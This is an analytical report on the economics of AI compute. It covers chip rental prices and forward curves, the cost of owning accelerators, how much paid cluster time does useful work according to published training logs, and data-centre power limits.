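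The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, has doubts about whether any of these indexes is good enough to settle contracts on. *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the questions the commission put to the industry in August. The commission believes private agreements between two parties account for most of the market's value. It also worries that a cloud company could move an index by changing its own posted rate. The private agreements are the larger problem for estimating a frontier developer's costs, because the indexes mostly track what smaller customers pay, and a developer with a three-year-old contract may be paying much more or much less.

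Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). If that pays for the 110,000 chips that SpaceX agreed to supply, and a month has 730 hours, the price is about $11.46 per chip-hour. These are probably Blackwell chips worth about 2.5 H100e each, so Google pays around $4.50 per H100e-hour, well above the rent of an actual H100. Part of the difference must come from features the H100e doesn't count, such as memory and 4-bit arithmetic. The H200, which has the H100's arithmetic units with more and faster memory, also rents for more. Ornn listed it at $6.53 in late November, about twice the $3.08 for an H100 on the other index.

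### Term rates and the forward curve

The hourly price of a contract depends on its length. Traders use three rates, which Salas explains in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*. The spot rate is today's price for capacity rented immediately, whether or not the rental can be interrupted. A term rate is today's price for capacity over a fixed period, such as a year. A forward rate is the price that term rates imply for a later period. Suppose a chip rents for $8 an hour on a one-year contract and $7 on a two-year contract. Ignoring interest, two years at $7 cost the same as one year at $8 and a second at $6, so the forward rate for the second year is $6. Forward rates for a series of future dates form a forward curve.

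A falling forward curve suggests traders expect more supply or weaker demand, and a rising one suggests they expect a shortage. Before 2026, long contracts were cheaper than on-demand rental, and in January 2026 the midpoint of the one-year H100 price range was still about a third below the on-demand price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, when Silicon Data launched its own forward curve, that by April some buyers were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure chips for later.

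The November 2025 curve implied a later B200 price of $3.91 an hour, but the actual price was $7.21, 84% higher. The curve correctly combined the prices of its day, but those prices were set when H100 rents had just reached their low and most buyers expected a glut. Memory prices and demand for coding agents surged afterwards. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

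Forward prices for compute are also less closely tied to current prices than those for gold, because nobody can store an accelerator-hour. If gold for delivery next year is too expensive, a trader can buy gold today, store it and sell it forward, which keeps the two prices in line. A trader in compute could take a two-year contract and sublet the second year, and SemiAnalysis has heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters, but this is far from routine. The forward curve is best read as a summary of what buyers and sellers currently expect. CME Group's planned futures would let a developer fix a price up to 36 months ahead, in units of 730 accelerator-hours, but they would settle in cash and not guarantee any chips.

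### Did SpaceX cut its prices?

In late November 2026 several outlets reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35%. The reports all rely on one note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients, so they count as a single source. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that SpaceX lowered the price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, roughly what its largest customers pay. Google, for example, pays $11.46.

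Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, confirmed part of this on 28 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises as Smaller Deployments Get Cheaper* (2026) reports him saying that prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer, but that some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive and SpaceX's average price was rising. The cut for small clusters almost certainly happened, since the seller has admitted it, but nobody outside SpaceX can check the average price.

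According to the same note, Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. Musk disputes the wider implication and says Anthropic wants to rent much more.

Ornn's indexes suggest that the market's cooling was not limited to SpaceX. By 23 November, the B200 had fallen 9% and the H200 16% from their peaks two weeks earlier, and the B300, a faster Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% from its peak in mid-October. At $10.87 an hour, the B300 was still expensive by earlier standards. A few weeks of falling prices could be a pause or the start of a long decline, and the H100's price history since 2023 includes both.

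### What an hour costs the owner

An owner's cost per hour follows from this formula, with all the costs counted per year:

hourly cost = (depreciation + financing + electricity + space, network, staff and repairs) ÷ hours sold

Depreciation is the purchase price divided by the years of useful life. Financing is the interest on the money used to buy the equipment. An owner that keeps its chips for its own research divides its costs by the hours it uses instead of the hours it sells.

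This calculation uses a server with eight B300s, at Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $43,000 a chip. It assumes that the rest of the server, the network between servers and the storage add 50%, for a total of about $65,000 per accelerator, and that the equipment lasts five years. It also assumes an interest rate of 7%, which is reasonable for a well-regarded borrower. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that 96% of the neocloud CoreWeave's debt carries that rate. Because the owner repays the loan gradually, the calculation applies interest to half the purchase price.

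SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s, the rack version of the chip. That is 2.1 kilowatts per chip, so a one-gigawatt site holds about 480,000 chips. If cooling adds a quarter to power use and the average load is 80% of the maximum, the two adjustments cancel out and the average draw is also 2.1 kilowatts. The remaining assumptions are an electricity price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, data-centre rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, and 3% of the purchase price each year for network connections, staff and repairs.

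| Yearly cost | One accelerator | Eight-chip server | One-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation over five years | $13,000 | $104,000 | $6.2 billion |
| Financing at 7% | $2,300 | $18,200 | $1.1 billion |
| Electricity | $1,100 | $8,800 | $0.5 billion |
| Space, network, staff and repairs | $5,700 | $45,800 | $2.8 billion |
| Total | $22,100 | $177,000 | $10.6 billion |

Dividing the total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $2.52 per accelerator-hour. If the owner sells only 85% of the hours, the cost per hour sold rises to $2.97. These figures assume a gigawatt of IT power. If the gigawatt were the facility's total power, at a ratio of 1.3 to IT power, the site would hold only about 370,000 chips, and most of the costs would shrink in proportion.

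Several of these inputs are round numbers. Of three possible changes, each made separately, shortening the useful life from five years to three has the largest effect, raising the cost from $2.52 to $3.51 an hour. Memory has become more expensive since 2025, and a purchase price one third higher would raise the cost to $3.18. Buyers of CoreWeave's newest bonds want 15 to 16%, and interest at 15% would raise the cost to $2.82.

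With any of these changes, the owner's cost would still be far below the late-November rent of $10.87. At that rent, an owner would recover the full $65,000 cost of a B300 in about nine months, after paying for electricity and upkeep. This margin exists only because buyers want more chips than they can get.

### Electricity is a small part of the bill

Electricity accounts for about 5% of the B300's yearly cost. It is a smaller share of the rent, even for an older chip such as the H100. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the other computing equipment need 1,453 watts. With 30% more for cooling and electrical losses and an average load of 75%, the average draw is about 1.4 kilowatts. That comes to some 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $740 at 6 cents each. Electricity is therefore 2.7% of a year's rent, which is $27,000 at $3.08 an hour. With the chip at full load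 all year and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the share would still be only about 6%.

An owner therefore has good reason to pay extra for power that arrives early. At the late-November rent, a one-gigawatt site full of B300s would bring in about $125 million a day, and its electricity would cost about $1.4 million. Even if power from temporary generators cost five times the normal price, using it would cost far less than the rent lost by waiting for a grid connection, although a site may be unable to get enough power at any price.

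### How long does a chip stay useful?

Depreciation is the largest cost in the table, and it depends on how long an AI chip is assumed to remain useful, which people in the industry dispute. Many cloud companies have spread the price of their AI chips over six years in their accounts. Critics think two or three years is more realistic. Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two, each one does far more work per watt than the last, and customers will pay less for an old chip once they can get a new one. Depreciation on a B300 is $32,500 a year if its purchase price is spread over two years, and $10,800 a year if it is spread over six.

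Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up different kinds of lifespan. Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years measures only the time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it. Afterwards the chip can still run finished models, smaller experiments or coding agents, and it is worth keeping as long as its rent exceeds the cost of keeping it on. For an H100, electricity, space and upkeep come to about $4,900 a year, or 56 cents an hour, assuming a total purchase price of $51,000 and the same space and upkeep assumptions as for the B300. Even when rents were at their low in October 2025, a one-year contract paid three times that much.

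The rise in rents in 2026 was evidence against the two-year view. SemiAnalysis reports that customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, and that some committed to their H100s through 2028. A chip that went into service in 2023 and stays under contract until 2028 will have earned revenue for about five years. *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor newsletter, argues that the rising price of memory also supports the value of chips already installed, because a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later.

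The H100's own record shows how much those later years matter. If an owner had bought H100s in mid-2023 for $51,000 each, including servers and networks, and rented them out on successive one-year contracts at the middle of SemiAnalysis's range, the rates would have been about $2.98, $2.30 and $1.85 an hour. After three years, with every hour sold, each chip would have earned about $47,800 above its running costs. That is slightly less than it cost to buy, so an owner that had to scrap the chips then would have lost money even before interest. A fourth year at the April 2026 rate of $2.40 adds about $16,100, which puts the owner about $13,000 ahead per chip before roughly $7,000 of interest. This modest profit is largely due to a shortage that few people had predicted.

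Those who doubt the longer lives mainly reply that high rents for old chips may reflect a shortage of new ones, and that such rents can disappear quickly. The one-year H100 rental rate fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, when supply caught up. SpaceX plans to add to the supply by installing large numbers of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could also free capacity for American developers.

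Demand could also weaken. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were undercutting each other. Developers cannot keep paying more for chips and charging less for tokens unless each chip produces more tokens. Salas answers that cheaper tokens can increase total demand: if the price halves and usage grows fivefold, revenue rises 2.5-fold. But Phillips reports that customers' spending on AI has slowed sharply even as their usage has surged, and that the heaviest users' spending has slowed the most. If that continues, it will be hard for rents to stay where they are.

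A power shortage can shorten the life of a chip that is still profitable. A megawatt of power for computing equipment supports about 690 H100s or 480 B300s. At $3.08 an hour per H100 and $10.87 per B300, the H100s bring in about $2,100 an hour and the B300s about $5,200. Depreciation and interest on the B300s take roughly $840 of that. An owner that has run out of power but can still buy chips would therefore earn more by replacing working H100s with B300s. The H100s could move to a site with spare power, if there is one. In 2026 the power shortage seems to have affected the life of old accelerators less than the chip shortage, which lengthens it.

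The evidence so far favours a useful life of four to five years for the H100, but it is weaker for Blackwell. Buyers of the H100 in 2023 paid a normal price, and an unexpected shortage followed in the fourth year. Anyone buying a B300 now is buying during the shortage, when prices for the whole server are high, and may face a glut later.

### When owning is cheaper than renting

An on-demand customer pays only for the hours it uses, while an owner pays for the whole year. Owning is therefore cheaper once the chip is busy enough:

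break-even utilisation = owner's cost per available hour ÷ rent per hour

The table applies this to the B300. The rents in the table are averages over the chip's whole life, and today's rent is a poor estimate of that average.

| Average rent over the chip's life | Five-year life, 7% interest | Three-year life, 7% interest | Two-year life, 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.87 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
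| $7.00 | 36% | 50% | 72% |
| $4.00 | 63% | 88% | never |

If rents stayed at their level of late November 2026, a buyer would break even by using the chip less than half the time, even on the most pessimistic assumptions. If rents averaged $4 an hour, close to what B200s rented for in the spring, whether buying is cheaper would depend on the chip's useful life. An H100 costs its owner about $1.93 an hour, assuming it lasts five years. The owner breaks even if the chip is in use 63% of the time at a rent of $3.08, or 82% at $2.35. In October 2025, a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, less than the cost of owning, so even constant use would not have justified buying a new H100 unless the buyer expected rents to recover. IntuitionLabs estimates more simply that rent at $3 an hour adds up to the price of an H100 within one to two years, but this leaves out the server, the building and the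 interest.

Utilisation matters less to a frontier developer than the table suggests. No cloud company will supply 100,000 chips on demand, so the realistic alternative to buying is a multi-year contract under which the developer pays for idle hours too. The developer can therefore compare the two hourly costs directly, and at late-2026 prices owning looks much cheaper. Owning a new Blackwell chip costs about $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, while renting under Google's agreement with SpaceX costs $11.46 per chip-hour.

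Developers still rent because $31 billion of equipment for a one-gigawatt site is difficult to finance, and because a new site takes too long to build when a competitor can offer chips next month. A short contract also leaves the risk of falling prices with the chips' owner. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity, but the agreement can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If rents halve that year, Anthropic can negotiate a lower price or leave SpaceX with the chips.

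## How much of the paid time does useful work: logs from operating clusters

Google, Meta, ByteDance and several smaller organisations have published logs of how much of their paid chip time does useful work. In the best long training runs, training progresses 93 to 97% of the time, but the chips do far less arithmetic than their peak speed allows. Shared research clusters, where many people run short jobs, lose more of their paid time.

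### From a paid hour to a useful one

Some chips have no job, because the operator keeps them in reserve or because the free ones are too scattered to fit the next job in the queue. Once a job is assigned chips, it must load its software, data and model weights before it can start useful work. If hardware fails, the job loses whatever it has done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Even when all the hardware works, chips wait for data from one another, and a busy chip rarely calculates at its peak rate.

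These losses multiply. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, measure Google's TPUs with a product of three factors that comes close to this one:

useful share of peak = share of chip time allocated to jobs × goodput × MFU

A cluster that allocates 95% of its chip time, with a goodput of 90% and an MFU of 25%, does useful work at 21% of its peak arithmetic rate.

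The fullest recent log is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI company, trained the language model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Goodput was 77.0% and MFU averaged 18%, so the chips did about 14% of the arithmetic they could have done at peak speed. An estimate from the model's size and training data gives a similar figure, 13%. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each weight in use, and Beam uses 23.4 billion weights per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The goodput figure counts as lost the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Without those days, it would be about 83%.

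### Why bigger jobs stop more often

Suppose each chip fails independently at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. In an ordinary training job, one failure stops every chip, so a job on N chips fails at a rate of Nλ, and the average time between interruptions is 1/(Nλ). Doubling the number of chips halves that time. If one chip runs for an average of five years between failures, a job on 16,000 chips runs for an average of 2.7 hours between interruptions, and a job on 100,000 runs for 26 minutes. Network links also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites the same five-year figure for the link between a server and its switch, so link failures alone would stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour on average.

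Meta's records roughly follow this rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, an average of one every 2.8 hours. All but 47 were unexpected. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The average time to failure fell from 47.7 days for 8-GPU jobs to 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, so jobs with 128 times as many GPUs failed about 145 times as often.

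The rule predicts the trend better than the level. Scaling the 7.9-hour figure to 16,384 GPUs gives a failure every half hour, but Kokolis and colleagues project one every 1.8 hours because they start from the larger cluster's average of 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers. That rate also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year as driver bugs and bad network links came and went.

Failures can also rise faster than the number of chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one every 2.6 hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 100,000 would have one every 50 minutes, but Meta puts the interval at 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, which may cause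 failures that a smaller one doesn't have.

Training software can also affect how often runs are interrupted. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a conventional model had 175 incidents in three months of training. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token and needs more custom code, had 125 in one month on the same cluster. Reflection, however, found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on the training software.

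### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating lost work. If a job pauses for w minutes to save, and does so every T minutes, it spends a share w/T of its time on saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs T/2 minutes of repeated work. With M minutes between failures, that is a share T/(2M). The sum of the two shares is smallest when

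T ≈ √(2 × w × M)

The projected time between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs is 1.8 hours, or 108 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues give five minutes as a typical time to save a checkpoint on Meta's research clusters. The best interval between checkpoints is then √(2 × 5 × 108), or about 33 minutes, and the job loses about 30% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. If saving takes only ten seconds, the best interval falls to six minutes and the loss to under 6%. Restarts add to these losses. The formula is approximate and works best when the interval is much shorter than the time between failures.

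Developers have since nearly eliminated the pause. The chips copy their state into the server's ordinary memory while they continue to train, and a separate program writes it to storage. In ByteDance's tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, a standard method stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds per checkpoint, and the new one stopped it for 0.04 seconds or less. Saving after every training step slowed the job by less than 0.9%. Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint of Beam every 250 steps and calls the overhead negligible.

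### The cost of a restart

Because checkpoints take so little time, most of the remaining loss comes from detecting failures and restarting. In the Beam run, the median time from a failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, of which 5.5 went to detecting the failure, shutting the job down and assigning chips. The restarted job ran slowly at first, taking a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses about an hour in total. The job restarted 103 times, and 19 times it crashed again before returning to full speed. The slow running reduced average MFU to 18%, from 21% in steady operation. Goodput does not count this slowdown as a loss, so goodput alone understates how much computing is lost to failures.

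Some faults give no error message. A stalled job can sit idle for 30 or 60 minutes before standard communication software times out. GPUs that produce wrong numbers without reporting a fault can take even longer to find. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find them.

The largest jobs also take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, only 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, are productive.

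To shorten the stall, Meta divides the job into replicas, each of which trains a complete copy of the model on thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts and the others keep training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes per failure, which raises the productive share to 80%. The method changes how much data the model trains on at each step, which could affect the model's quality. Meta found no significant harm, but tested this on only 256 GPUs.

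Google uses a similar approach. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes hardware interruptions several times an hour during training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs. The software drops the group of chips containing the fault and continues with the rest. This delays training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would delay it by 10 minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. *Gemini* (2023) reports 97% for an earlier, smaller job, up from 85% for Google's previous models.

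| Job | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Meta (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 2.8 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance, conventional model (2025) | 9,600 Hopper GPUs | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, Google (2025) | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | under an hour | 93% |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | about 32,000 GPUs | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, projection (2026) | about 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with replicas |
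| Beam, Reflection (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | about 5 hours | 77% |

Companies define goodput slightly differently, so small differences in the table mean little. Since 2024, companies have mostly increased the size of their jobs while keeping goodput about the same. Beam is the exception, with low goodput despite using a modest number of chips. It was Reflection's first openly released model and was trained on new hardware. Reflection restarted the job for the last fifth of the training steps with all its fixes, such as better fault detection and different checkpoint timing, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%.

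*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, simulates training jobs on up to 2.4 million chips, each interrupted once a year. With the Gemini 2.5 approach, goodput falls from 88% at 150,000 chips to 40% at 2.4 million. If the chips form 16 groups that train separately and merge their weights from time to time, goodput falls only from 99% to 86% over the same range. The assumed failure rate is pessimistic. The rate works out to about one interruption per chip every 3.3 years in Beam's log and less than one every nine years in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, so real clusters could be several times larger than the simulated ones for the same goodput. But the simulation assumes that recovery takes the same time at every size, and Meta's measurements suggest it does not.

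Failures disrupt reinforcement learning less, because most of its chips generate attempts independently. Reflection ran this stage on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, using roughly 80% of them for inference. Only about 16% of the failures hit the chips that adjust the weights and forced the whole job to restart. The software repaired the rest locally while training continued.

### Busy chips that do little arithmetic

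At a goodput of 97%, eliminating every failure would add only 3% to a job's output, but improving MFU can add much more. ByteDance raised MFU 1.25-fold during its conventional run and 1.58-fold during its mixture-of-experts run by occasionally stopping the jobs to install faster code. These deliberate restarts made up 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted across 778,135 training jobs. ByteDance also learned to update code without giving up the machines, which cut the interruption at 16,384 GPUs from 768 seconds to 65.

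Beam's steady MFU of 21% is within the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training. When Reflection trained the model on longer texts, MFU fell to 13.7% and then to 7.7%. Reflection's MFU calculation omits the arithmetic for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. That arithmetic grows with the length of the text, so the true decline was probably smaller. Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning together run from 1 to 20%, but none of these logs includes a measured MFU for it.

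Waiting on the network is one reason MFU is low. Reflection found that one routine calculation took up so much of each chip that it held back communication with other chips. Replacing that calculation shortened every training step by 10%. Other slowdowns are temporary. *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average speed loss of 35% when background programs or network problems interfere with a job. A job slowed in this way is still running, so its goodput may look normal.

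Small models have a different problem. They give a chip too little work at once. *Neurograf v1* (2026) compares models of five sizes on the same four H100s. MFU was 12% for the smallest model, which has 160 million weights, about 50% for those with 560 million to 3.2 billion, and 42% for one with 6 billion. A researcher who tests ideas on very small models may therefore get about a quarter of the arithmetic per hour that they would get with somewhat larger ones.

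Cluster operators often report "GPU utilisation", which usually means the share of time a chip is running any program, and is easy to confuse with MFU. *SAKURAONE* (2026) gives a median of 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers, and much lower figures for small jobs. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, median GPU utilisation was 97 to 99% in 2023, but the chips' processing units were active only about 40% of the time, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

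### Research clusters

The two Meta research clusters ran 4 million jobs in 11 months. More than 90% of the jobs fitted on one server, but they used less than 10% of the GPU time. In the larger cluster, 60% of jobs finished normally and 24% stopped with an error. Hardware faults hit only 0.2% of jobs, but these were mostly large jobs and accounted for 19% of the GPU time.

Jobs were even shorter on the Shanghai laboratory's 4,704 A100s between March and August 2023. The median job lasted two minutes, and about 40% of jobs failed. In one of the laboratory's two clusters, tests of partly trained models made up 93% of jobs but used 0.8% of the GPU time. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, made up 3% of jobs and used 94% of the time.

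Failed jobs waste less GPU time than a high failure rate might suggest. Many of the Shanghai failures were programming mistakes, such as a wrong file name, that ended a job within a minute or so. Hardware and storage faults accounted for 11% of the failures but 82% of the GPU time in failed jobs. Much of that time was still productive, since a pretraining job that fails can resume from its last checkpoint.

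Short jobs waste GPU time in less visible ways. In one test of a model's programming ability, the GPU sat idle for the first 30% of the job while the software loaded the model and prepared the data, and for the last 19% while the CPU checked the answers. *Firepool* (2026) reports that getting a GPU ready on LinkedIn's clusters also takes 22 to 200 seconds, unless one has been prepared in advance. A 200-second delay hardly matters to a job that runs for several weeks, but it would more than double the length of a two-minute job.

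### What a useful hour costs

The cost of a productive hour is the rent divided by the allocated share and the goodput. Dividing by MFU as well gives the cost of the arithmetic. The table shows both costs for an H100 at the late-November rent of $3.08 an hour, using its 16-bit peak speed.

| Example | Allocated | Goodput | MFU | Cost per productive hour | Cost per 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
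| Well-run long job | 95% | 97% | 35% | $3.34 | $2,700 |
| Long job with Beam's averages | 95% | 77% | 18% | $4.21 | $6,600 |
| Very small experiments | 83% | 75% | 12% | $4.95 | $11,600 |

The first row combines the best logs with the top of Denain and Wu's range. The last row uses the utilisation of Meta's larger research cluster and the MFU of the smallest Neurograf model, but its goodput is a guess because none of the logs include goodput for small experiments. Denain and Wu warn that the same spending can buy different amounts of computation for experiments and final runs, and here the amounts differ by a factor of about four. The difference would be smaller for experiments on models with a billion weights or more.

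Failures alone can substantially raise the cost of a productive hour. That hour would cost $7.00 if 44% of paid time were productive, as Meta projects for a 100,000-GPU job, and $3.85 if 80% were.

### Queues, priorities and spare chips

These prices give an operator a reason to fill every hour, but a full cluster makes people wait. In a simple queueing model, jobs of varying length arrive at random at a single machine. If the machine is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length. That is four job lengths when the machine is busy 80% of the time, and 19 when it is busy 95% of the time. Waits are much shorter on a large cluster because it has many machines, but they also rise steeply as it fills up.

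A cluster can have long queues even when much of it is idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) tracked a shared cluster for ten days. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs on one GPU and two days for jobs on several, while overall use of the GPUs' computing power was 29%. A researcher running a one-day experiment on several GPUs there typically waits three days for the result. If each result determines what to try next, the researcher can run about ten experiments a month, compared with thirty if the GPUs were available immediately.

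Some of this waiting comes from fragmentation, where the free chips are scattered across partly filled servers. In a simulation in *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), the next job needed more than 30 empty servers. Only 20 to 30 were empty, although another 60 to 80 partly filled servers had more than enough free GPUs between them. The job waited while 10 to 20% of the cluster was idle. Moving small jobs onto fewer servers made room for it within seconds.

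Google reduces the problem with optical switches that can join blocks of 64 TPUs from anywhere in a system of 9,216 (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). In the first generations, a job that needed 128 chips could start only when 128 adjacent chips were free. Wongpanich and colleagues report that scheduling losses across Google's internal TPU fleet were below 5% for jobs of every size. Medium-sized jobs lost the most because the scheduler tends to evict them first. Restarting very large jobs wastes a lot of computing time, and very small ones usually finish before their chips are needed for other jobs.

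Pre-emption means evicting a running job to make room for a more important one. It lets an operator fill the cluster with work that can wait, such as evaluations, and still start urgent jobs quickly. Meta's research clusters were 83% and 85% busy under a rule that protected every job from eviction for its first two hours. A job that saves its state hourly loses half an hour of work on average when the scheduler evicts it. Repeated failures add to these losses because a job can evict others each time it restarts. One 1,024-GPU job at Meta crashed and restarted 35 times, evicting other jobs 548 times. In the larger cluster, such evictions caused 16% of the useful work lost to hardware failures.

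Spare machines avoid some of this, and a long job needs few of them. For a job on 1,024 servers with 16 GPUs each, ByteDance keeps four spare servers ready, enough for 99% of failures. These spares take up about 1,500 GPU-hours a day. If using a spare saves 700 seconds compared with restarting the whole job from the queue, each failure wastes about 3,200 fewer GPU-hours. The spares therefore save more GPU-hours than they take up if the job fails at least once every two days, and a job of that size fails several times a day.

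Google and Reflection each hold back more, one ninth of the chips. Google's system has 144 blocks, and running four jobs of 2,048 chips leaves 16 of them free. Reflection gives its main job only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. It picks the best-performing servers in the rack for that job and runs low-priority work on the other two servers until the main job needs them.

Research jobs need spare capacity for a different reason: nobody knows when a researcher will have an idea to test. Keeping a cluster 85% busy instead of 95% raises the cost of each busy hour by about 12%. That is worth paying if it cuts a wait from two days to a few hours, and filling the spare capacity with low-priority jobs that can be stopped at once recovers part of the cost.

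## Whether there is enough power to run the chips continuously

A data centre with a firm grid connection can draw its full power at almost any hour of the year, so working chips rarely sit idle for lack of electricity. Getting the connection is the hard part. Servers arrive within months of an order, but a gas turbine may take five years, so some chips and buildings have to wait for power. How much this slows a developer depends on how much power the chips actually draw and what a rich company can do about delays in connecting to the grid.

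### From the chip to the grid

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but a data centre has to supply well over twice that for each chip. The table shows the power needed per H100, from the chip itself out to the whole data centre. The figures for the server and the other computing equipment come from Epoch AI, and cooling and electrical losses are assumed to add 30%.

| Stage | Added watts per H100 | Running total |
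|---|---|---|
| The chip | 700 | 700 |
| Rest of the server: processors, memory, fans | 575 | 1,275 |
| Network, storage and other computing equipment | 178 | 1,453 |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 436 | 1,889 |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its IT equipment. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* gives typical values of 1.1 to 1.8 for modern data centres. A gigawatt of facility power could run about 626,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.1, but only 382,000 at 1.8. Operators usually quote a yearly average, but cooling takes more power on hot afternoons, when the local grid may also be under strain, so the grid connection has to be larger than one sized for the average PUE.

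An old building with spare power can't always run new AI servers, because many existing buildings cannot remove so much heat from so small a space. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then need as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

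### Rated capacity and average draw

A data centre that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), which is 1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres run at an average load of 60 to 80%, so a gigawatt of capacity uses 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year.

The average for all data centres is lower still. S&P Global reports IEA estimates for 2024 of about 415 TWh of consumption and almost 100 gigawatts of capacity. Spread over the year, that consumption is an average draw of 47 gigawatts, a little under half of capacity. EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026) cites a capacity of 103 gigawatts from JLL, a property company. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, which implies an average draw of about 54% of that capacity. Both percentages are rough estimates, since capacity grows during the year and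 definitions of it vary. But the gap between them and Epoch AI's range makes sense, because ordinary data centres keep servers in reserve for busy hours, which few owners of AI chips can afford to do.

The IEA notes that data center operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first, then add servers gradually. All of a local grid's capacity can therefore be reserved while much of it goes unused.

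### Power swings during training

The chips in a training run all pause their calculations at the same time to combine results, so their power use rises and falls in step. The IEA describes repeated swings of more than half of an AI data centre's rated server capacity within a second. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, pauses for checkpoints or communication could change the site's demand by tens of megawatts at once. Failures also cause sudden drops in demand. A job on 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts of IT power, and Meta projects that a job of that size would stop every 18 minutes. Each time, the grid would lose much of that load without warning.

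A grid must balance supply and demand from second to second, and power stations cannot follow swings in demand this fast. Small swings make lights flicker, and large ones repeated at the wrong frequency can damage generator shafts.

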